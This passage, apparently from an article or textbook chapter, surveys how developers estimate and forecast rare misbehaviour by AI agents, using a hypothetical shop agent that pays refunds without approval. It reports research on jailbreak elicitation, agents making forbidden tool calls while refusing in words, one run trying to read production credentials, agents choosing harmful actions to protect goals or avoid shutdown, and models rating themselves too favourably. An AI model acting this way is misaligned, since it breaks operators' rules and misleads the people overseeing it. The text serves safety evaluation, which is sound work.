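Further theorems, some with extra assumptions, cover common defences. A fixed opening prompt that encourages good behaviour, like the shop's instructions, increases the length of text that guarantees an attacker success, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies become part of the context and make bad behaviour less likely, so the attacker needs more text. If the developer generates n replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker's text needs to grow only with the logarithm of n.

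Wolf and colleagues also tested models from the Llama 2 family on behaviours such as agreeableness. They estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. A chat model lost its good behaviour within a few sentences, about as the theory predicted. β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the same model before safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to separate from the rest, which would shorten the text an attacker needs.

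Critics mostly object to the assumptions. The theorem requires splitting the model's distribution into two parts, one of which stays bad whatever text comes before it. Any distribution can be split in two, but a part that sometimes produces good sentences after the right prompt doesn't meet this requirement. The mixture also implies that the model behaves as if it were inferring which of two fixed characters wrote the prompt and then continuing as that character. That is a substantial claim about how language models work, and the theorem follows from it by fairly basic learning theory.

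Suppose a model writes a bad sentence with a probability of one in a million, independently of everything before it. Bad behaviour is possible in this model, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply, because the probability of a text of n bad sentences is 10^(−6n), which shrinks too fast for the model to contain a bad component with a fixed weight. The output of real language models depends heavily on context, so they are more like the mixture than like this example, but how closely they fit the mixture is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the true components from a model, so their experiments used separately trained models as stand-ins. They acknowledge that scoring behaviour sentence by sentence is a simplification and that their guarantee covers only the next sentence.

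*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It shows, under its assumptions, that models trained on a corpus containing harmful behaviour will imitate that behaviour, and it derives a lower bound on the probability that an attacker can still elicit it after safety training. It also proposes a change to safety training that improved results on two benchmarks, so a risk that is unpreventable in the paper's sense can still be reduced.

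These results give the shop good reason not to rely on a low measured rate when a customer chooses words to get money. They are much weaker evidence about the risk from a clerk's careless note, because the theorem proves that a bad text exists, but not that anyone will write it by accident.

### What clean tests rule out

The shop could estimate how often its agent breaks the rule by running it many times on simulated complaints. If it saw no unapproved refunds in 300 runs, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, because an agent with that rate gets through 300 runs without a violation about 5 per cent of the time. That 1 per cent is called the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. After n runs without a violation, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

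| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Violations per million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound applies only to the mix of complaints in the test. If real customers write about different problems, the true rate could be higher than any figure in the table.

Angell and colleagues measured how much a single test can miss. They asked five fairly small, safety-trained open models 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any wording designed to defeat the safety training. They compared one greedy answer per question with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.0, using another model to judge whether each answer was harmful.

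| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column shows the percentage of questions that each model answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts, not the percentage of attempts that produced harmful answers. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 74 per cent. The number of attempts can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them beyond 1,000 attempts.

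Counting questions with at least one harmful answer also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of questions would appear in the last column by mistake. Olmo-3-7B's low figure suggests the judge was more accurate than that, at least on refusals, but its errors could still account for a small part of the increase.

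These results support a modest version of the argument from positive probabilities. For many questions, safety training made harmful answers rare, but they still appeared within a feasible number of attempts. For most questions put to Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B, however, 10,000 attempts produced no harmful answers, and the experiment can't show whether the probability of one is one in 20,000 or one in a trillion.

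### Sampling from a worse model

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, and it still gives poor estimates for events rarer than about one in 1,000. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, an old statistical technique. The idea is to sample from a different model q that misbehaves often, and then to correct for having done so:

```
estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)
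```

Here x_1 to x_k are outputs sampled from q, h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and p is the original model's probability of an output. On average, the estimate equals the true probability that the original model produces a harmful output.

Suppose the shop's agent has a probability of 0.0001 of issuing an unapproved refund in one particular context. In 500 ordinary runs, there is a 95 per cent chance that the shop would see no such refund. Now suppose an altered model issues one with a probability of 0.5. In 500 runs it makes about 250 unapproved refunds, and each is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of about 0.0001 for the original agent. In this ideal case the typical error is under 5 per cent, and ordinary sampling would need about five million runs to be as accurate.

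Angell and colleagues achieved a much smaller gain. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. A harmful answer can take many forms, and the altered model makes some much more likely and others only slightly more likely. The ratio p/q therefore varies from answer to answer, which makes the estimate noisier.

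The method fails if q gives zero probability to a harmful answer that p could produce. That answer would never appear in the sample, and the estimate would be too low without any sign of a problem. Angell and colleagues avoid this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the altered model's, or by letting the original model take over after the first few tokens. They make the altered model by shifting the original's internal activations towards unsafe answers, which requires access to the weights that a shop that rents its model wouldn't have.

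Estimates that took less computation made it possible to measure how much the exact wording of a question matters. Grok-3 reworded 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one question, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10^−12 in the original wording to 1.5 × 10^−3 in the worst rewording. For another, it rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent. These are the most extreme results from 25 rewordings, and nobody could confirm a figure like 5 × 10^−12 with 10,000 samples. Even so, the estimates changed by several orders of magnitude, so a probability measured for one message is little help in predicting the probability for the next customer's message.

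### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A developer can test only a small share of the prompts a system will receive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict how the system will respond to the rest from a pattern in the worst test results. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one output sampled for it shows the unwanted behaviour. The chance of at least one such output across a set of prompts depends on all their elicitation probabilities, just as the chance of a violation during a run depends on every step. The largest probabilities often account for most of the risk, but many small ones can also add up to a high total.

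Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, −log Q(n) falls by a constant factor each time n is multiplied by ten. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. In base 10, −log Q(n) has then fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will fall to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.2 and 1.7 per cent. A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts and found no elicitation probability above one in 10,000 would therefore have reason to expect one above 1 per cent among 100,000 prompts.

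Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest values in a test set. Their main experiments tested four Claude models on automatically generated requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. To save money, they mostly calculated the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, instead of sampling answers and judging them. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent were that close.

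The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the results. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is. In a smaller experiment, which did sample full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of whether the worst probability would exceed one half were correct 75 per cent of the time.

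The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and they rely on the assumption that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. That assumption would fail if customers learned which complaints produce refunds. The line is also fitted to only ten values, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

### Events too rare to check

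Estimates of probabilities near one in a billion are hard to check. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) present the most advanced method for a fixed prompt in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Like Angell and colleagues, they sample from an altered model and correct for the alteration, but they train the altered model's weights and don't need any examples of the rare event to start with. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events defined by whether particular tokens appear in the output, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95 per cent of its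 estimates for these events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

The models were GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters, both very small by current standards. Longer outputs also make the estimate harder, because the correction p/q for a whole text is the product of the corrections for its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differed by 10 per cent in the same direction at every token, the correction would reach nearly 14,000 after 100 tokens. A few outputs would then dominate the estimate, and a sample that missed them would give a figure far too low, though Yang and colleagues note that such a sample can look stable.

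Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied rare inputs instead of rare draws. They asked how often a model that always picks the most likely token would pick a particular one, given a random input. For the rarest tokens, methods that search for inputs producing the token often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero, although the token did occur. Someone who trusted that zero would conclude that the event was impossible. A rival method avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its estimates varied more.

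All their models had between one and four layers, and the inputs were random tokens, not real requests. The reference values were also uncertain. They came from about four billion samples, in which an event with a probability of one in a billion turns up only about four times, so the typical error for such an event is 48 per cent. Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are evidence about risk and do not certify that a model is safe.

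The probability of a rare behaviour can be estimated for current commercial models if the behaviour comes in degrees. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models give extremely long responses, using only prompts and responses. Their method breaks one rare event into several more common ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, about a tenth of their random prompts produced at least 878 tokens. They then generated variations of those prompts, kept the ones that still reached 878, and found that a tenth of these reached 1,719. In the next round a tenth reached 8,118, and in the last round about a third reached the target of 20,000. Multiplying these fractions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335) gives a probability of about 0.03 per cent. The estimate required 3,700 responses.

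An unapproved refund has no obvious intermediate stage of this kind. Yang and colleagues make the same point about an agent that deletes important data. They suggest guiding the search with a related signal, such as the probability of a delete command, but counting only actual deletions.

Eshra and colleagues also found that their estimates changed by up to a factor of 100 when they generated the random prompts from a different model's vocabulary. The estimates therefore depend on both the model and the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. They checked their method against direct sampling in four cases where the event was common enough to sample directly, and they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

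### From answers to actions

None of these results comes from an agent carrying out a task. Angell and colleagues judged single answers, Wolf and colleagues proved a theorem about the next sentence, and Parulekar and Liu counted single tokens. Jones and colleagues came closest to studying actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 in cases where no tested prompt had yet made the bad choice more likely than the other. They caution that a model's choice between two listed options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

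*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) recorded whole agent runs and found that harmful actions were common in one agentic test setting. There, 76.8 per cent of runs ended in either a harmful action or a refusal, and 59.0 per cent of those were harmful, so 45.3 per cent of all runs were harmful. The tests set the agent's goal against the harm it could cause, so this figure is not an estimate of how often agents do harm in ordinary work. But ten runs in that setting would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Developers should look for contexts like this one before making elaborate estimates of one-in-a-million events.

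A run has many steps, so a forbidden action also has more chances to occur than in a single answer. If the action has a one-in-a-million probability at each of 100 steps, its probability over the whole run is about one in 10,000. A million runs would then produce about 100 such actions, instead of the one expected from a million single answers. As with the refund rule, the calculation includes only steps at which the agent could break the rule.

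Importance sampling extends to runs in principle. The probability of a run is a product of the agent's probabilities and the environment's, and the environment responds in the same way to a given action whichever model chose it. Its factors therefore cancel, and the correction for a run is

```
Π  P(a_t | h_(t−1)) / P′(a_t | h_(t−1)),   t = 1 … T
```

where P′ gives the altered agent's probabilities. The shop would not need to know how likely a database error or an angry reply is, but it would need a realistic simulation that produces them. Angell and colleagues give a similar formula for conversations, with a simulated user in place of the environment, but left it untested because of the computing cost. The product now runs over every token the agent writes in the whole run, reasoning included, so the instability that Yang and colleagues describe for long outputs would be much worse.

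A shop can't make thousands of real payments to see which ones go wrong, so it needs a simulation, and an agent may behave differently if the simulated database or customers are unrealistic. Some actions are easier to judge than answers, though. A short program can check each refund against the list of approvals without error, as long as the list is right, but a person or another model would still have to recognise a promise of money in an email.

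## Predicting what an agent will do

A shop that can't test its agent on every complaint might still try to predict how the agent will handle the next one. It could predict whether the agent will succeed, which actions it will take, or whether it will break a given rule, and it can be right about one of these and wrong about another. In the espresso refund, the shop could have correctly predicted that the customer would get the money and the case would close, while wrongly predicting that the agent would email a manager before paying or that it would follow the approval rule.

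Forecasts of rule-breaking are hard to judge because violations are rare. If the agent pays 6.9 per cent of large refunds without approval, a forecaster who always predicts obedience is right 93 per cent of the time but never predicts a violation. Relying on the agent to forecast its own success is also a problem, because Rabanser and colleagues found that models had improved little at telling their own successes from their failures.

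### Written plans

Before acting, the shop's agent might write a plan: look up the order, email a manager, wait for approval, issue the refund, tell the customer. The plan then becomes part of the context, like the shop's rule, and affects later actions only by changing the logits. After the look-up, the words "email a manager" make the next tool's name more likely to start with `send`. No program checks the next call against the plan unless a developer adds one.

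In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents carry out their stated plans. Three models each wrote a plan for a task, then worked on the task in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in context. A program checked whether the agent had carried out all the steps that the program could match to actions, in the planned order. It ignored extra actions in between. On three benchmarks of household tasks, web browsing and software repair, 12 to 45 per cent of runs kept to the plan, depending on the model and benchmark. On a fourth, WebArena, 42 to 68 per cent did.

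Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household simulation ALFWorld, they kept to 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 per cent of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. These percentages are rough, because it is often unclear whether an agent followed its plan. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed only modestly with each other (0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the program's judgements matched theirs about as well. Departing from a plan can also be sensible. If the database shows that the machine cost $80, the agent has no reason to email a manager.

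A good plan did not make success much more likely. Another model rated the plans from 0 to 3. DeepSeek-V4's plans for ALFWorld averaged 2.84, but the agent completed only 48 per cent of the tasks. Across the settings examined, the correlation between a plan's rating and task success never exceeded about 0.18.

Oota and colleagues then had code control the order of the work, so the agent could not skip ahead. DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld rose to 56 per cent when the code made the model follow one fixed plan, and to 84 per cent when the code split the task into subgoals and gave each to a separate worker. The rate reached 92 per cent when the code tried several plans and a judge picked the best run, though part of that gain comes from the extra attempts.

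Developers also write plans for their agents. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents repaired software. The standard plan was to find the fault, write a test that reproduces it, change the code and test the change. Devstral-small consistently went through these phases in order but added others, while GPT-5 mini usually skipped writing the test that reproduces the fault. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced departures from it and raised the success rate, as one would expect if a plan works only through the context and loses influence as other text accumulates. Agents that received no plan fell back on routines from their training. These routines partly matched the standard plan, so some of the apparent obedience was not due to the instructions.

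A plan can also disappear when the harness replaces a long context with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines what such summaries leave out. In its ProgramBench runs, the opening message gave the agent three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real programming sessions, instructions about how to work or what to leave alone were dropped from summaries about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

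An agent that loses a description of the program can often recover it from the files it has already written, but it cannot recover a lost rule that appeared only in the context. Salle and colleagues studied people's instructions rather than agents' own plans, but "wait for approval" is the same kind of text as the instructions that summaries tended to drop.

### Words that contradict actions

An agent's action can also contradict text still in its context, or the answer it would give if asked. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this in a small grid where the model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also asked the model separate questions about the grid, such as whether a wall blocked a given direction. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked but still chose to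 move that way.

Three cases chosen as illustrations can't show how often this happens, but the researchers got broader evidence by interrupting the model's reasoning at many points and forcing an immediate choice among the four moves. The move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 during the last quarter. The most probable move typically settled about halfway through. When the model announced a choice in its reasoning, the most probable move had nearly always settled already, a median of 523 tokens earlier.

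The researchers recorded 682 changes in the model's favourite move for which they also had its answers about the grid. At least one answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of these cases. Of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, 66 happened while all the answers stayed correct. Knowing that a model has the facts right is therefore not enough to predict its move.

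They measured the mismatch with a quantity they call the belief-action gap:

```
gap = max_b V(b) − V(a)
```

Here a is the move the model made, and V(b) is the estimated value of move b to the model, averaged over the positions it might believe it is in. The researchers estimated those beliefs from the model's internal activations and the values from its choices. A gap of zero means that no other move had a higher estimated value. The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.27 after reasoning. However, even after reasoning, the estimated values predicted only 45 per cent of the model's moves in new positions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Part of the gap may therefore come from errors in V.

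Although the announced choice usually came late, the reasoning text strongly affected the move. The researchers added a sentence saying that the second most likely move was correct. If the eventual move had a probability below 0.7 at that point, the model switched to the suggested move every time. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. A neutral sentence changed the most likely move in only 9.6 per cent of cases overall. One mistaken sentence in the shop agent's reasoning, such as "a manager has already approved this", could have a similar effect.

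In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for agents that refuse a request in words but carry it out with a tool. They gave six models simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and asked for confidential data, usually in wording designed to defeat safety training. In about 4,500 runs, the system prompt told the model to check that each call was authorised, but 219 of them still contained both a refusal and a forbidden call. The mismatch was most common in GPT-5.2 when the prompt encouraged tool use. In those runs, 211 of its 266 refusals came with a forbidden call.

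The study counted a refusal only if it appeared in the model's final message, after the last tool call. In some runs the model may have fetched the records before declining to pass them on. The 219 cases are therefore weak evidence about whether a refusal predicts the next action, but they show that a company can't rely on the final message to find out what its agent did.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt to get around its safety guidelines and that it should not help. It then reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, and used one of them to try to read four production credentials. Software outside the model blocked the calls, but the model had made them despite correctly concluding that it should not help.

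### Asking the model about itself

The shop could also ask the model how often it would pay a large refund without approval. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such self-reports from 12 models on nine evaluations, covering behaviours such as lying under pressure, giving in to users and breaking a company's rules. The 12 include three models counted twice, once with reasoning and once without.

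Each evaluation measured a behaviour under several conditions. In one, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and the conditions were academic subjects. They then compared the measured rates with various forecasts. A correlation of 1 means the forecasts and measured rates lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

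| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given its record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, given the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test items | +0.35 |
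| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Including the exact test items helped, but asking about the model itself did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error. A model's answers about itself also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (+0.25 against +0.27). The models seem to have been describing how AI assistants behave in general. The largest models tested were not clearly better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

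Models were also biased in their own favour when asked about themselves. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to a user's objections, whatever the subject. If the shop's agent answered "never" for every kind of complaint, the shop couldn't use those answers to tell which complaints are risky.

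The evidence is weaker for long interactions, which matter most for agents. In the agentic evaluations, the "exact test items" were only the opening state, so a forecast may have been poor because many turns of conversation are hard to predict. The researchers also excluded some leading models from these tests where they misbehaved so rarely that there was no variation to predict.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Me, Myself, and π* by asking models about single responses. Without reasoning first, the models predicted either a particular word in their reply to a prompt or the option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted their own responses better than other models did. GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were also closer to those choices than the answers it gave when it had to choose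 immediately.

Both findings can be true. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may have access to a property of a single reply because it computes that property while processing the prompt, but that no single computation contains how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. The shop wants to know how often. Fine-tuning four models on their own records taught them to predict some of these rates, but it also changed their behaviour, so the forecasts partly described how the models behaved before the training.

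### Beliefs about the case

The shop could instead ask the agent about the specific case, such as how likely it is that a manager has approved the refund. Smolin and Wilder (2026) found in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that such answers can predict decisions well. They gave models 500 cases of each of three problems: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which version of a social-science experiment will produce the higher result. They asked 16 questions about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

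They then tested whether a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's inferred degree of belief, could account for all the answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed that

```
ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = α_j + β_j × ln(z / (1 − z))
```

where α_j and β_j are the same for every case, and the researchers estimated them from a separate set of cases. Suppose z is the shop agent's belief that a manager has approved a refund, with α at −4 and β at 2. The chance that it pays is then about 2 per cent when z is 0.5, 50 per cent when z is 0.88, and 87 per cent when z is 0.95.

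For highly capable models, this simple formula worked well. Predictions of one kind of answer, using z inferred from the other kind, put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of z. Less capable models were much less predictable.

This seems to conflict with the results from the grid, but gpt-oss-20b is a fairly small model, so capability may explain the difference. The tasks also differ, since Smolin and Wilder asked for single decisions rather than a sequence of moves. They found that inferred beliefs change as a model reasons, so if the shop collects a probability from the agent at the start, it may be out of date by the time the agent pays. A belief also predicts only the decisions that depend on it. If the approval rule is no longer in the context, the agent may pay the refund even though it would correctly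 answer that no manager has approved it.

### Scoring recorded actions

Someone with access to a model's probabilities can learn about its behaviour without questioning it or running it as an agent. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) takes recorded runs by other agents and calculates how likely the agent under study would have been to take each recorded action.

Suppose that in a recorded run of the espresso complaint, the agent emailed a manager after the database returned the price of $140. To score this step, the shop's harness builds a context from the recorded history, and the model computes the probability of the recorded call without generating a new call or sending an email. If we count only the first token of the tool's name, `send`, the shop's agent assigns it a probability of 0.844 (natural logarithm −0.17). A second version of the agent, whose harness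 has dropped the approval rule, assigns it 0.114 (natural logarithm −2.17).

Fujikawa and colleagues repeat this for every recorded step and subtract each agent's average, so that an agent doesn't stand out merely because it gives higher probabilities to everything. The remaining numbers are the agent's coordinates on a map. If ℓ_i,t is agent i's log probability for step t, and ℓ̄_i is its average over all M steps, the distance between agents i and j is

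```
D = √( (1/M) × Σ [(ℓ_i,t − ℓ̄_i) − (ℓ_j,t − ℓ̄_j)]² )
```

If the recorded run had only two steps, and both versions of the shop's agent gave the first step, the look-up, a probability of 0.98, the distance between the two versions would be about 1.0.

In the main experiments, the models chose actions without writing any reasoning first. For most agents, the probability of an action is hard to compute because it requires a sum over all possible reasoning texts, and this setup avoids that sum. The researchers scored 100 open-weight models on 500 recorded ALFWorld runs, containing 10,388 steps, and predicted each model's success rate from the results of the other 99. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual success rates for predictions based on either the model's size or its position on the map.

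| Environment | Model size | Nearest models on the map | Regression on map coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| TextWorld | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BFCL | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MiniWoB++ | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

All the recorded runs came from ALFWorld, where the forecasts were most accurate. The map had a smaller advantage in TextWorld's text games, and it gave less accurate forecasts than model size did on MiniWoB++'s web tasks. A company would probably need recorded runs from tasks like its own.

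The map also helps predict which actions an agent will take. In the researchers' tests, models close together on the map took more similar sequences of actions than models of similar size did. In ALFWorld, their sequences were also more similar than those of models with similar success rates.

The distances are less reliable as measures of how much two agents differ. The researchers compared them with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, calculated here over whole runs. Their theory estimates this divergence as half the average run length times D², but guarantees the estimate only for agents that behave very similarly. For 28 pairs of models, the estimates ranked the pairs almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.95) but were typically 7.5 times too high.

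The method also can't detect differences in situations that the recorded runs never reach. If none of them includes a refund above $100, the two versions of the shop's agent may look identical. Even when a recorded run includes one, a single step hardly affects the map. If two agents differ by 2 in log probability at one step out of 10,000 and agree at all the others, the distance between them is only about 0.02. To predict violations, the shop would do better to collect many decisions about large refunds and measure the probability of an unapproved payment at each. But the shop would need access to the model's probabilities for text it hasn't generated, which many commercial services do not provide.

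### Records of past behaviour

In Blandfort and Pawar's study, forecasts based on other models' measured behaviour were the best on average, with a correlation of +0.53. They worked very well for some behaviours, since models tend to find the same academic subjects hard (+0.83) and to exploit flawed scoring in the same situations (+0.89). They were much worse on two evaluations based on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, with correlations of +0.38 and −0.09. Models break a company's rules in different situations, so the shop can't assume that complaints that cause trouble for one model will cause trouble for another.

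An agent's own record was a weak guide to its behaviour in other conditions. The researchers gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4, each model's record in some conditions and asked it to predict the rates in others. The average correlation was +0.28, but it was −0.12 on the evaluation where other models' records had failed. Testing the models on newly written scenarios of the same general kind gave an average correlation of +0.14, although it reached +0.56 on one evaluation of harmful behaviour by agents. Good results on scenarios invented to resemble real complaints may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent will handle the real ones.

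An agent's past choices are more informative about some stable tendencies. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models had consistent preferences, such as avoiding tedious work, and more capable models had stronger and more consistent ones. A developer could use a record of these choices to predict which of two permitted tasks an agent will pick, but a preference between tasks is not evidence that the agent will follow a particular rule.

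Correct behaviour can make a later violation more likely. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that decide which items in a queue to release. In the affected models, correctly releasing one allowed item that resembled the forbidden ones made the agent more likely to release later items that it should have held. In the shop, the agent might correctly pay a $140 refund that a manager has approved, and then pay the next customer $150 without checking for approval. Stating each item's status wherever the item appeared removed at least 87 per cent of the effect in every model tested, so the shop could have its database return "manager approval: none" with the order.

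### Average forecasts and the worst case

A forecast can be good on average and still be of little use for ruling out violations. Correlation measures only whether the forecast rises and falls with the true rate, so a forecast that puts every violation rate at a tenth of its true value still has a correlation of 1. The map's forecasts for ALFWorld had a typical error of nine percentage points. An error of that size is small enough to allow a choice between agents that complete 50 and 80 per cent of their tasks, but too large to distinguish a violation rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent.

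Even an exact average does not determine the worst case. Suppose the shop knows that its agent breaks the rule in a share m of large refunds. At most m/q of those refunds can then come from complaints with a violation rate of q or more, since a larger share would push the average above m. If m is 0.1 per cent, at most two refunds in 1,000 can come from complaints with a violation rate of 50 per cent or more. But one in 1,000 could still come from a complaint that produces a violation every time. Like forecasts that extrapolate from the worst test prompts, these limits hold only if future complaints resemble the tested ones.

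## Restricting which tokens the model can generate

A developer can rule out some outputs completely by changing the decoding rule, whereas good forecasts and tests that find no violations still leave some chance of one. In constrained decoding, the software sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero at each step, so the output must fit a given format.

### From a schema to a mask

The developer first describes the permitted text. The description can be a JSON schema, like the one for `issue_refund`, or a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid strings from smaller parts. Programs such as XGrammar and Outlines turn the description into a parser that reads text piece by piece and tracks what may come next. For simple formats, the parser can be a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them.

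Suppose the shop's harness lets the model reason freely and switches on the constraint when a call begins. The software then repeats these steps for every token of the call:

1. The model computes a logit for each token in the vocabulary.
2. The parser works out which tokens could come next in a text that still has at least one valid ending.
3. The software sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. This pattern of allowed and forbidden tokens is the mask.
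4. Softmax shares out the whole probability among the allowed tokens in their original proportions (renormalization).
5. The decoding rule picks a token, and the parser moves to its next state.

If A is the set of allowed tokens and c the text so far, the new probabilities are

```
q(v | c) = p(v | c) / Σ p(u | c),   over every u in A,   if v is in A
q(v | c) = 0                                             otherwise
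```

After `"amount":`, for example, the schema requires a number, so the mask keeps tokens that can begin a number and removes those that begin a word. The parser also has to track unfinished names, so after `issue` it allows only `_refund`.

Masking slows generation only slightly. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that masking increased the time per token by 8 per cent in a test with Llama-3.1-8B.

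### What the mask guarantees

Any output the model finishes will fit the format, so the harness never receives a completed call with a missing argument or an invented tool name.

However, the model may reach the length limit before it completes a valid output. The usual mask allows any token that can still lead to a valid output, however long, so a model could keep opening braces until it ran out of tokens. When Dang and colleagues limited function calls to 128 tokens, only about 95 per cent of the masked JSON outputs were valid. Their own version of the mask also forbids tokens that would leave too little room for a valid ending. All its outputs were valid, and it was 10 per cent slower than unconstrained generation.

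A valid call can still be wrong. In the same tests, a model with ordinary masking called the right function with the right arguments only about 70 per cent of the time. The shop's schema would also accept a call that refunds someone else's order.

The shop could write its limit into the format, so that the parser accepts only amounts up to 100. This would guarantee that no customer's message could lead to a call for $140, which an instruction can't do. But the model would still be generating a refund for a $140 machine. In the espresso case it gave `140` a probability of 0.90 and `100` a probability of 0.08. If the remaining 0.02 is on other permitted amounts, masking `140` raises `100` to 0.80, and the customer will probably get $40 too little. With a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits, the refund might even come out as $14, because the model could write 1 and then 4 before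 the mask forbids the 0.

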